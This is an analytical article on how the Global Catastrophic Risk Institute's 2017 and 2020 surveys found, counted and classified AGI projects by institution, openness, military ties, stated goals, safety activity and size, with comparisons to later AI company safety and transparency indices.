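# Surveying AGI projects: how to classify them by goals, openness and safety activity, and what that says about risk

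## What a survey of AGI projects is and where the method came from

A survey of AGI projects lists the teams trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and classifies each by features that matter for public policy, such as where it works, what it wants AGI for and how it treats safety. Two such surveys exist, both from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72. For both surveys, the researchers read public project websites, scholarly papers and press articles, then put each project into categories.

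### What the surveys mean by AGI

In both surveys, AGI means AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, while narrow AI works within one field or set of tasks. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue might also have beaten him at multiplication and a few other basic tasks, but at nothing else. Most AI research was narrow when they wrote their survey.

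The definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill. A system could be general without being very sophisticated, although generality takes some sophistication and most people who talk about AGI presume that it would be highly capable. "Human-level AI" does set a level, since it means intelligence comparable to a person's, but it needn't work the way a person's does. A chess program, for example, can win by brute-force search where a human player relies on intuition. Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. A common proposal is that it would start from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself, and the seed would not have to be general.

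The definition also covers parts of two neighbouring fields, cognitive architectures and brain emulation. A cognitive architecture is a model of the overall structure of a mind, human or otherwise, and many aim at generality. A brain emulation is a biological brain reproduced in a computer, and GCRI treats it as a type of AGI. The surveys therefore include psychology laboratories and neuroscience consortia alongside OpenAI and DeepMind.

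Companies define AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) found no agreed definition, although *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had proposed one. OpenAI's definition, from 2018, is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has described a common view that AGI must match people at all tasks. All three require AGI to match or exceed human performance, whereas GCRI compares AGI with the human mind only in breadth. A 2026 chatbot that can handle law, code and medicine could therefore count as general under GCRI's definition, but it would be debatable whether it met OpenAI's.

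Money can depend on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A company that announces it is building AGI may therefore mean something different from what a GCRI researcher understands by the term, which complicates a method that depends on such announcements.

### Why count the projects

Before 2017, writers on AGI policy had proposed international treaties, national regulation, review boards for risky research, and even global surveillance to catch secret projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues complain that this literature had little basis in what AGI developers were doing. The complaint is fair, because the drafters of a treaty need to know which countries host the work, and a university review board has no power over a start-up.

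Even a simple count of projects helps in assessing risk. In a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, teams race to build AGI first and can gain time by skimping on safety. The danger in that model is greater when there are more teams, when each team strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's, and when the teams are close in ability.

The 2020 survey took its questions from this earlier debate. It used the same seven attributes as the 2017 survey:

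- type of institution: a university, company, government body or nonprofit, or no institution at all. Different hosts call for different rules.
- open-source code: whether outsiders can get the project's source code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that openness could tighten a race to AGI, while the AGI developer Ben Goertzel prefers it to development inside large corporations.
- military connections, because states might pursue AGI for military dominance.
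- nationality: the country that leads the project, and any partner countries.
- stated goals: what the project publicly says its AGI is for. Teams that disagree about goals have more reason to race.
- safety activity, which the surveys call engagement on safety.
- size, as a rough stand-in for the ability to build AGI, which outsiders can seldom judge.

The last item is where public text falls furthest short of what policy needs. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that capability matters more than size, and that size could mislead. Talent, funding, computing power and the soundness of a technical approach all affect capability. Projects often don't report the first three, and experts disagree about the fourth.

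### From comparing designs to asking about policy

Lists of AGI projects predate the interest in policy. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, describes the field's history. Its author, Pei Wang, leads NARS, a project that appears in both his own list and GCRI's survey. In its account, AI research began with the thinking machine as its ultimate goal. In the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream turned to specialised systems, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007. A book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin gave the field its name, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many of these people used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant, adding the "G" to distinguish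 it from specialised work.

AGI is a small field with many rival designs, so researchers have written papers comparing them. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite eleven, published between 2007 and 2016. These papers discuss selected examples, covering how each system works, how far it has progressed and how promising its approach looks.

Wang still maintains a classification of this technical kind, which sorts thirteen projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce and the path they take. The aspect may be any of five: the brain's structure, outward behaviour, problem-solving capability, a set of cognitive functions, or some general principle of rationality. On the path, developers may build separate functions and then connect them, design an overall architecture first and fill in the modules, or extend a single core technique. Wang classifies ChatGPT, which represents all large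 language models, under behaviour and a single technique. To be listed, a project must be clearly oriented to AGI, still very active and well documented in technical publications. Wang notes that the last condition excludes many recent projects.

An engineer can learn a lot from such a table, but it doesn't show a legislator who pays for the work, which country's law applies or whether anyone on the team worries about accidents.

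Baum's 2017 survey was the first to examine active AGI projects in terms of ethics, risk and policy. Unlike earlier surveys, it tried to find every such project. Completeness matters more for this purpose than for a technical comparison, because a dozen good examples are enough to explain the main design ideas but not to identify the jurisdictions an agreement would have to cover.

The 2020 survey widened the search and tightened some of the classification rules, so a difference between the two surveys could come from a real change in AGI projects or from the new method. To tell these causes apart, Fitzgerald and colleagues reclassified the 2017 projects under the new rules and added projects that the first survey had missed. They called theirs "just the second survey" of its kind and the first to track change over time.

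### Since 2020

No third survey of the whole field appears to have followed. The pieces that have come out since then are partial.

The closest in spirit is *China's Advanced AI Research* by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They described work at about 30 Chinese organisations and said their list was not exhaustive. They rejected the term AGI because they thought it ties the goal too closely to human intelligence, and used "general AI" for broadly capable software that can act on its own in new situations. They also covered brain-computer interfaces, because linking a person to a machine might be another route to advanced intelligence. CSET also searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 for research related to AGI and concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. Both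 studies were meant to monitor one country, a narrower purpose than GCRI's.

Other lists cover the best-known companies. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* names firms that have explicitly said they intend to build AGI or superintelligence, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a database updated in November 2026, covers companies' money, staff and computing power. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades large developers on what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades them on their safety practices, each using many indicators.

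Attention moved from the long list to the short one for understandable reasons. Many of the projects in the 2020 survey were tiny, and some were one person's hobby. Meanwhile AGI went from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for the leading labs, as Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) put it. Epoch AI holds that a handful of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems. If that is right, someone worried about those systems learns more from studying a few companies closely than from reading brief entries on seventy projects.

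The short list can miss newcomers, though. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that benefits if the sector looks active, counts more than 40 new AI labs that raised $40 billion over three years. How much they matter is open to dispute. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* looks at six of them, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and forecasts that three will not reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. Regulators cannot learn the labs' goals or precautions from a forecast of who will catch up, but a new census could include questions about them.

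### How text becomes a category

Social scientists call the central step in these surveys coding. A coder reads text about a project and assigns the project a category on each attribute, which makes it possible to count, for example, the academic projects with military ties. The codebook is the set of written rules that say which evidence leads to which category. The unit of analysis, meaning whatever gets its own row in the resulting table, is the project, which may be a whole company or one group inside it.

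The 2020 entry for ACT-R is an example. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a theory of human cognition and a software framework for simulating it. John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University leads the work. The survey treats ACT-R as the unit and the university as its host. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded it as follows.

| Attribute | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of institution | academic | Carnegie Mellon is a university |
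| Open-source code | yes | the project's website offers the software |
| Military connections | yes | US Office of Naval Research funding, reported in a 2016 paper; five US military bodies on the website's list of collaborators |
| Nationality | USA, no partner countries | location of the lead institution; no active partner confirmed |
| Stated goals | intellectualist (to advance knowledge) | the website describes academic research and mentions no broader impacts |
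| Safety activity | unspecified | no evidence cited |
| Size | medium | in the codebook, roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff, adjusted for other signs of size |

Some of these codes need no judgment, such as recording Carnegie Mellon as a university in the United States, but others depend heavily on the coding rules. ACT-R's website lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, yet the coders recorded no partners for the project because the list included researchers who had since moved on to other projects, and they could not confirm from the website that any partner was still active. They nevertheless cited five military bodies on the same list as evidence of a military connection.

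Both decisions are consistent with the codebook, under which a partnership must be formal and active to count, but any identifiable military connection counts, however limited. But a reader who saw only the totals would find a project with military ties and no partners, and could not tell that both decisions were based on the same web page.

"Unspecified" means that the coders did not find enough information to make a judgment. Anderson's group may have thought about safety and published nothing, or may never have seen a reason to think about it.

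Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge how much interpretation their classifications involve. They revised the categories as they read, changed a few codes from 2017 on reflection, and asked readers to treat the results as one view of the field. They also printed an entry for every active project, with links to the evidence, so anyone who disagrees about ACT-R can check the sources and recode it. Deciding whether to include ACT-R at all is harder than coding any of its seven attributes, because its website presents it as a theory of how people think. Fitzgerald and colleagues included it because they believed that it, like every other project in the survey, could become AGI or contribute to it, whether or not it used the term.

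## Deciding what counts as a project, and finding the projects

The AGI developer Ben Goertzel has described the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", and Fitzgerald and colleagues agree. To produce a definite list of projects, they gathered candidates from many sources, checked each for recent activity, and judged which ones were trying to build AGI. Small changes to this procedure can raise or lower the total by dozens of projects.

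### Where the candidates came from

Fitzgerald's team started with the 2017 list and added projects they already knew, projects that readers of the first survey had suggested, and others they found in eleven earlier technical surveys. They went through every issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the proceedings of every AGI conference from 2018 to 2020, because Baum had already covered the earlier years. They also ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a company directory) and GitHub (a site for storing and sharing code), then followed up the papers and web pages they found. They did most of the work between June and September 2020. Readers could not suggest projects for the new survey before it came out, so the team sent a draft to selected colleagues.

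The 2020 survey added Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions as sources, which changed the kind of project found as well as the number. An AGI journal leads mostly to academics, whereas all 14 projects found through Crunchbase, a directory of companies, were private corporations. In GCRI's first count, private corporations hosted 11 of the 45 projects active in 2017. After the wider search, the figure for 2017 was 32 of 70. Both counts describe the same year, so anyone comparing the two published surveys could mistake the effect of the wider search for rapid growth in corporate projects.

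### Active, inactive, or AGI in name only

A project counted as active in 2020 if it had a visible update, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website, from 2018 to 2020. The update didn't have to report progress on AGI, since the research might be going on in private. For the 2017 figures, the window ran from 2015 to 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues dated projects using the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, and the founding dates given on the projects' sites. A project that launched its website in 2018 but gave 2016 as its founding year would count as active in both periods.

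A three-year window suits academic groups that publish slowly, but closures show up late. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counts as active in 2020.

A project can also be labeled "inactive" when at least some of the people behind it have carried on in another listed project. Maluuba, a Montréal company, left the list because Microsoft had bought it and folded it into Microsoft Research AI, which has its own entry. Claes Strannegård of Chalmers University in Sweden moved from a project called Alice in Wonderland to another called Animats, which is also on the list.

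The team then sorted the candidates into five bins:

- active AGI projects: 72 entries.
- inactive AGI projects: 5 entries, for projects that were active in 2015–2017 but not since, and for which there was something new to record.
- other notable projects: 69 entries, including long-dead AGI projects, work on related hardware or safety, and some narrow AI groups.
- other projects: 39 entries that claimed a focus on AGI but showed little work on it.
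- candidates not worth including, which the team neither listed nor counted.

To enter the first bin, a project had to call itself an AGI project or be trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The team put the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in the third bin because they study the safety of advanced AI and don't build it. Brain-inspired chips from Intel and Tsinghua University also went in the third bin. Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a brain, made the main list, but the US government's BRAIN Initiative did not, because it aims to understand the brain.

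Fitzgerald's team describe most of the 39 ventures in the fourth bin as small corporate projects listed on Crunchbase or GitHub. "Corporate" doesn't seem to fit many of them, since 31 of the 39 entries link to GitHub repositories and many of those are one person's code or notes. They include a program that plays checkers, a Python library for handling dates and times, several reading lists and what appears to be an undergraduate thesis. Three companies advertised AGI on Crunchbase, one for developing medical treatments, one for investment and one as part of a "cognitive computing framework", but none had a working website.

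The survey acknowledges that some of these ventures may have been doing AGI research without publicizing it, and that others may have used the term to attract attention. If it had counted every venture that used the term, its total would have been 111 instead of 72.

But they set no threshold for how much activity is enough, and some decisions look close. The Apollo Program for AGI, run by the company Montréal AI, is among the 72, although its entry quotes ambitious statements of purpose and notes that the associated GitHub pages contain no AGI code. One repository, an artificial-life simulator by George Kour, appears in both the third and fourth bins, which suggests that the coders sometimes found the line hard to see.

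### What the first survey missed

Of the 72 active projects, 33 had appeared in Baum's 2017 survey and 39 were new to the list. The new search methods produced 26 of those 39: 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. With only the old methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues would have found 13 new projects, for a total of 46, one more than Baum's 45. Almost all of the 60% increase over three years therefore came from the new search methods.

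A better comparison uses the revised 2017 count of at least 70 projects. This adds 25 to Baum's 45, because 24 of the 39 newly listed projects were already active in 2017, and the team also found BasicAI, a small project that was active that year but had since stopped. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had gone and 15 others had started, which makes 72.

One can also work out from the published size figures how much of the field the first survey covered. Both columns of counts below use the 2020 size categories.

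| Size of project | Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | Found by the 2017 survey | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 70 | 45 | 64% |

Baum's 2017 list included 20 of the 21 projects of medium size or larger, missing only a company called Graphen, but just 25 of the 49 smaller ones. It was therefore a poor guide to the total number of projects. The omissions hardly matter to someone worried about a large laboratory, but they matter more to someone who thinks a breakthrough could come from a small team, which the 2020 survey treats as a serious possibility.

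These percentages are upper limits, because nobody knows how many projects both surveys missed. The usual way to estimate an unseen population is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then take a second catch and see how many are marked. If the two catches are independent, the marked share of the second catch should roughly match the marked share of the whole lake. In symbols, with n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

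N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For AGI projects in 2017, Baum's list has 45 names and the 2020 team's list has 70, including all 45 of his. The 2020 team started from Baum's list, so this overlap was guaranteed and doesn't show how thorough either search was. The formula would give the length of the second list, 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, however many projects both searches missed, so the result is not evidence that the second list is complete.

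An estimate would need a second search by people who hadn't seen the first list. Suppose they found 50 projects active in 2017, of which 25 were among Baum's 45. The formula would then give 45 × 50 / 25 = 90, or 20 more than anyone has listed. Even that would probably be too low, because the method assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Large ones turn up in almost any search, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

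### Projects that left no trace, or none in English

Fitzgerald and colleagues identified six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence until later: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. No search that year could have found them. They may have been in "stealth mode", keeping quiet while they developed their products, or just slow to put up a website. It seems unfair to count them against the first survey. Excluding them, Baum found 45 of 64 projects, or 70%.

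The same six projects complicate the comparison over time, because the 2017 total of 70 includes projects that came to light afterwards, while the 2020 total of 72 can't include any discovered after it was compiled. If we count only projects that were publicly visible at the time, the number rose from about 64 to 72, an increase of about 12.5% instead of 3%. That growth is still modest and doesn't overturn the survey's conclusion that little had changed.

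The 2020 survey suggests that about six projects might likewise have been active but not visible at the time of its search. That estimate would be a weak basis for a forecast.

Six is probably too low, because it includes only projects that surfaced within three years. It leaves out any that stayed hidden longer or closed unannounced, and a secret military programme might never surface.

The team searched only in English, which left another gap, and they warned that they were especially likely to miss projects working in other languages. They found five projects based in China. Two years later, Hannas and colleagues listed about 30 Chinese organisations. That list had a broader scope, so it isn't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make five look like an undercount.

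### The deep-learning rule

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This rule shaped the list more than any other. Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

They had practical reasons. There was too much deep-learning work to examine project by project, and including it all would have obscured everything else and produced the "unremarkable finding" that a lot of people did deep learning. Groups that declared an interest in AGI were few enough to study properly.

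They also pointed to a technical dispute over whether deep learning could be extended into AGI. Some researchers, such as Paul Christiano, thought it could, while others thought it was fundamentally limited and expected AGI to need other kinds of algorithm. The sceptics they cite include Strannegård and Pei Wang, who may be right but had a stake in the answer, since they lead projects on the list that take other approaches.

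In effect, the rule set two standards. It included ACT-R for its potential to lead to AGI, even though ACT-R didn't call itself AGI, but a deep-learning group with the same potential had to say it was aiming for AGI. The survey acknowledges that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look substantially different, with major consequences for ethics, risk and policy.

The rule did admit the two deep-learning laboratories that were most open about wanting AGI, OpenAI and DeepMind. It worked less well inside large technology companies. The team classed Google Brain, then Google's other main AI laboratory, as narrow AI, even though its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI. In 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one of the best-known AGI developers.

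The team also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven big companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. They thought this notable, given how much money these companies had. The individual entries leave more room for doubt than the summary does. In Apple's entry, the team noted the company's reputation for secrecy and said it might be working on AGI. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the team saw no sign that the company's AI project, Einstein, was doing so.

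At least two of the seven have since become developers of general-purpose models. Alibaba's cloud division is one of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which concentrates on companies with the most capable models. Amazon is one of six companies assessed in every edition of the index, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, so they are at least candidates for AGI under GCRI's definition. These two cases show that a company's silence about AGI was a poor guide to what it would build, though they don't prove that the team misread the evidence in 2020.

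The institute's nine companies allow a rough check of how much of the gap between the 2020 list and today's leading companies comes from the rule and how much from the passage of time.

| Company in the Summer 2026 index | Place in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | on the main list |
| Google DeepMind | on the main list, as DeepMind |
| Meta | on the main list, through a Facebook research project called CommAI |
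| Alibaba Cloud | the team examined Alibaba and found no AGI project |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | absent, though founded in 2019 |
| Anthropic | founded in 2021 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | founded in 2023 |

Four of the six missing companies did not exist in 2020, so even a thorough survey that year could not have included them. These four make up nearly half of the companies that the institute graded six years later. The deep-learning rule explains Alibaba's absence and may explain Z.ai's, although English-only searching could also explain why Z.ai is missing. In this small sample, the survey's age accounts for more of the missing companies than the rule does.

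It is still hard to identify AGI projects by what companies say about themselves. Keep the Future Human, a website about the companies racing to build AGI, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and talks about "powerful AI" instead. According to the site, he has not explicitly said he wants to build AGI, though many people would regard what he describes as equivalent. Aguirre nevertheless lists Anthropic among the firms that have stated that they aim to build AGI. Requiring the word "AGI" might exclude one of the leading developers, but accepting synonyms would mean deciding which ones count. A new survey could avoid the problem by including deep-learning developers based on what their models can do, whatever they call their goal.

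### Companies, teams or models

Meta's place in the table also depends on the unit of analysis. Its 2020 entry covers only one of the company's AI research projects, CommAI, while DeepMind is listed as a whole organisation. The survey's unit is flexible enough to include both, as well as a single professor's theory and a consortium spread across 19 countries.

This flexibility makes some entries overlap. Ben Goertzel leads both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET uses technology from OpenCog. Henry Markram initiated both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the parent of two projects. A research assistant in Pei Wang's team at Temple University created ANSNA, a variation on Wang's NARS. Merging these four pairs would cut the total from 72 to 68, so the count depends little on the choice of unit, at least for the obvious cases.

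The choice of unit matters more for individual companies. If the company is the unit, Google has one entry, and a reader can't tell its AGI work from the rest of its research. If the team is the unit, someone has to decide which teams qualify, as happened with Google Brain, and a reorganisation can change the count. Models are easier to identify because they have names and release dates, but one company may release many of them, and a laboratory that has released none would not appear.

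The two company indices start from a short list, so they face a different problem, which is choosing whom to grade. For the transparency index, researchers score one flagship model from each developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 13 of the 23 developers contacted and leaves out those that released no model in 2025. The group has changed with each edition, from 10 companies in 2023 to 14 in 2024. The 2024 edition included only companies willing to submit their own transparency reports. Because the average score can change with the membership as well as with companies' behaviour, the six companies present in all three editions are useful for comparing editions.

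To choose which companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute first considers those that have deployed the most capable models, or did so in the past and still invest heavily in new ones. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. The institute also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence.

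This group has grown too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reported that there were eight by December, and the addition of Mistral in 2026 made nine. Mistral, the only European company, came last. One of the institute's main findings in 2026 is that inadequate safety is a global problem, with one failing company each from the United States, China and Europe. The institute could make that comparison only because the group included a European company.

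Selecting by capability avoids the main weakness of GCRI's deep-learning rule, since a company cannot escape notice by avoiding the word "AGI". But a start-up that openly aims for superintelligence and has deployed no model would not meet the institute's main criterion. GCRI, by contrast, listed the Canadian company Sanctuary AI while it was still in stealth mode.

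## Classifying projects by their goals

Once a project was on the list, Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for a public statement of what its AGI was for. Their codebook has six categories of goal, and a project can have more than one:

- humanitarian: to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by reducing poverty or disease.
- intellectualist: to achieve AGI as an intellectual feat, or to use it for intellectual ends.
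- profit: to make money for the people building it.
- transhumanist: to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself.
- ecocentric: to benefit natural ecosystems.
- animal welfare: to benefit nonhuman animals.

The coders accepted only explicit statements, not context, so a company did not get the profit code merely for being a company. The statements had to come from the project or its team members, preferably the leaders, not from a parent organisation. Baum was less strict about this in 2017.

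A stated goal can be either what the developers hope to achieve with AGI or what they intend to program the AGI to pursue. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, has published both. It wants a superintelligence owned by all mankind, and the machine's main objective would be, roughly, to maximise human happiness and distribute it more equally. For LIDA, a cognitive architecture from the University of Memphis, part of the evidence for a humanitarian goal is a paper arguing that robots need ethics to keep their actions beneficial to humans. That constraint on the machine doesn't explain why the developers want to build it.

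### What the projects said

The 2020 survey gives three sets of results, all under the same coding rules.

| Stated goal | Baum's 45 projects, 2017 | All 70 known projects, 2017 | 72 projects, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

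The last column adds up to more than 72 because 19 projects stated more than one goal. Two of them, SingularityNET and a tiny Irish venture called Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, stated four each.

Humanitarian goals replaced intellectualist ones as the most common kind between the two surveys, but most of the shift came from the second survey's wider search. Of the 45 projects in Baum's survey, 23 had intellectualist goals and 19 had humanitarian ones. Adding the 25 projects he had missed changed the counts for the same year to 28 intellectualist and 33 humanitarian. Over the next three years, the humanitarian count rose by five and the intellectualist count fell by two, a small change for a field of about 70 projects.

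Stated goals varied largely by type of institution. Of the 45 projects based at least partly in companies, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist ones. Eight of the nine projects with military connections also stated intellectualist goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude from this that the projects and their host institutions set the goals, not the militaries. That seems right, but the US Office of Naval Research presumably has its own reasons for funding cognitive science, and the codebook does not record funders' goals.

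Earlier writers on AGI had also worried that projects might seek military advantage or personal benefit for their builders. No project stated either goal, but this is only weak evidence that none has them, since people with either aim would have good reason not to mention it on their website.

### Where the rule strains

Only three projects, AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions, stated a profit goal. Three other companies rejected that goal outright: GoodAI, Vicarious and the Ukrainian company behind the WILLIAM project. GoodAI says on its website that building AGI is "not about making money". The remaining 39 corporate projects neither stated nor rejected a profit goal.

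Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of profit-seekers may be higher, and Baum wrote in 2017 that many companies "presumably seek profit" without saying so. That doesn't mean all 39 are hiding a profit motive, because a company can want revenue as a means to another end. OpenAI (2024), for example, explained its plans to restructure by saying that the success of its for-profit arm would keep the nonprofit well funded.

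The few profit codes are open to question. For Curious AI, a Finnish company, the coders cited its promise of "immediate savings over existing IT systems" and new business opportunities. Those are benefits to customers, whereas the codebook defines the profit goal as making money for AGI's builders. Cognitive Science & Solutions, an American company, had a web page about its many opportunities to "monetize our technology", but the coders left its goal unspecified. Going by explicit wording alone, I would expect these two codes to be reversed.

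The coders applied a looser standard to humanitarian goals than to profit goals. They coded Graphen, an American company, as humanitarian because it wanted to "make an impact in real life", but they did not consider its talk of "enterprise-ready" products clear enough to count as a profit goal. They also coded Facebook's CommAI as humanitarian for developing agents that are "useful for humans in their daily endeavours", a phrase that could equally describe a household appliance. The CommAI entry also cites the humanitarian aims of the Partnership on AI, which Facebook helped to found, even though the codebook excludes statements by related entities. A coder who applied one standard to both goals would probably find fewer humanitarian projects, or more profit-seeking ones.

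Projects that described their goals in similar words could also be coded differently. Cyc, a long-running American project to give computers common sense, is coded as humanitarian because it hopes to "stretch our human intelligence", while AIBrain, which wants to "augment human intelligence with AI", is coded as intellectualist.

DeepMind's entry is ambiguous in two ways. The company listed climate change among the problems it hoped AI would help with, and someone might want to stop climate change for the sake of people, ecosystems or both. The coders chose "humanitarian" because DeepMind had mentioned climate change in the context of humanity's greatest challenges, but Fitzgerald and colleagues admit that an ecocentric motive is plausible. The coders also recorded no intellectualist goal for DeepMind, although the entry quotes its commitment to "widespread public benefit and scientific discovery".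 They classified Cerenaut Research, an Australian company that hoped AGI would contribute to "advances in science, society, industry", as both humanitarian and intellectualist. Because of such cases, Fitzgerald and colleagues advise readers to treat the survey's results on goals more loosely than those on other attributes.

A bigger difficulty is that "humanitarian" covers aims that can conflict. As the survey points out, one project might seek prosperity and another freedom or happiness. Among the projects surveyed, New Sapience, an American company, wants the necessities of life to be almost free, while Olbrain, an Indian robotics company, expects robots to prepare space for human civilisation. New Sapience has also described plans to license its AGI to others, which is hard to reconcile with Big Mother's aim of a superintelligence that belongs to everyone.

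Fitzgerald and colleagues see a "modest consensus" for humanitarianism that could make projects less inclined to compete. The data show only that many projects describe their aims in similar terms. Two teams can both want to benefit humanity and each be convinced that only its own AGI would do so, and this preference for their own AGI drives competition in the race models.

### Coding the leading developers

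The same codebook can be tried on large AI companies. In its account of its restructuring, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The table codes these two statements under the 2020 rules and lists the codes Fitzgerald's team gave to four other companies' projects.

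| Developer | Wording | Date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "benefits all of humanity" | current | humanitarian |
| Anthropic | "for the long-term benefit of humanity" | 2026 | humanitarian |
| Google (DeepMind) | "widespread public benefit and scientific discovery" | 2020 | humanitarian |
| Meta (CommAI) | "useful for humans in their daily endeavours" | 2020 | humanitarian |
| Microsoft (Microsoft Research AI) | "probe the foundational principles of intelligence" | 2020 | intellectualist |
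| Baidu (Baidu Research) | no stated goal found | 2020 | unspecified |

The last four rows are six years old and describe research groups, so they are a poor guide to what those companies want now. Even so, four of the six developers have the same code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct rivals. The categories therefore do little to distinguish the leading companies from one another. They can still separate a typical company from a typical university laboratory, but a reader could usually do that just by knowing which institution runs the project.

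Classifications by goal also miss changes within a company. OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission in its annual US tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI said it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI and share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness in 2018. In 2021 it said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity. The 2024 return cut the mission to one sentence that mentions neither safety nor financial return.

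OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement in 2024, but the 2020 codebook would give every version the same humanitarian code. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. Willison's record shows that the word first appeared in 2022, although OpenAI had referred to safe AI since 2016.

Anthropic has changed its wording less. Willison (2026) also quotes its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit, which is also a humanitarian goal.

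A more useful codebook would split the humanitarian category into several questions: who is supposed to benefit, what the benefit is, whether profit comes second, and whether safety is a condition. OpenAI's 2016 and 2024 statements would then differ on the last two. Anthropic's prospectus would show a commitment to responsible development alongside a duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests. Coders would disagree more often with more questions to answer, but the answers would at least vary between companies.

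### Evidence beyond mission statements

One alternative is to infer goals from legal form. The crudest version would give every for-profit company the profit code, raising the 2020 total for that code from 3 to 45. That might be closer to the truth, but it would duplicate the survey's separate attribute for type of institution.

The duties attached to each legal form are more informative. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, describes a legally enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over those of investors. A public benefit corporation has a weaker duty, which does not require it to put humanity first in every case. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit.

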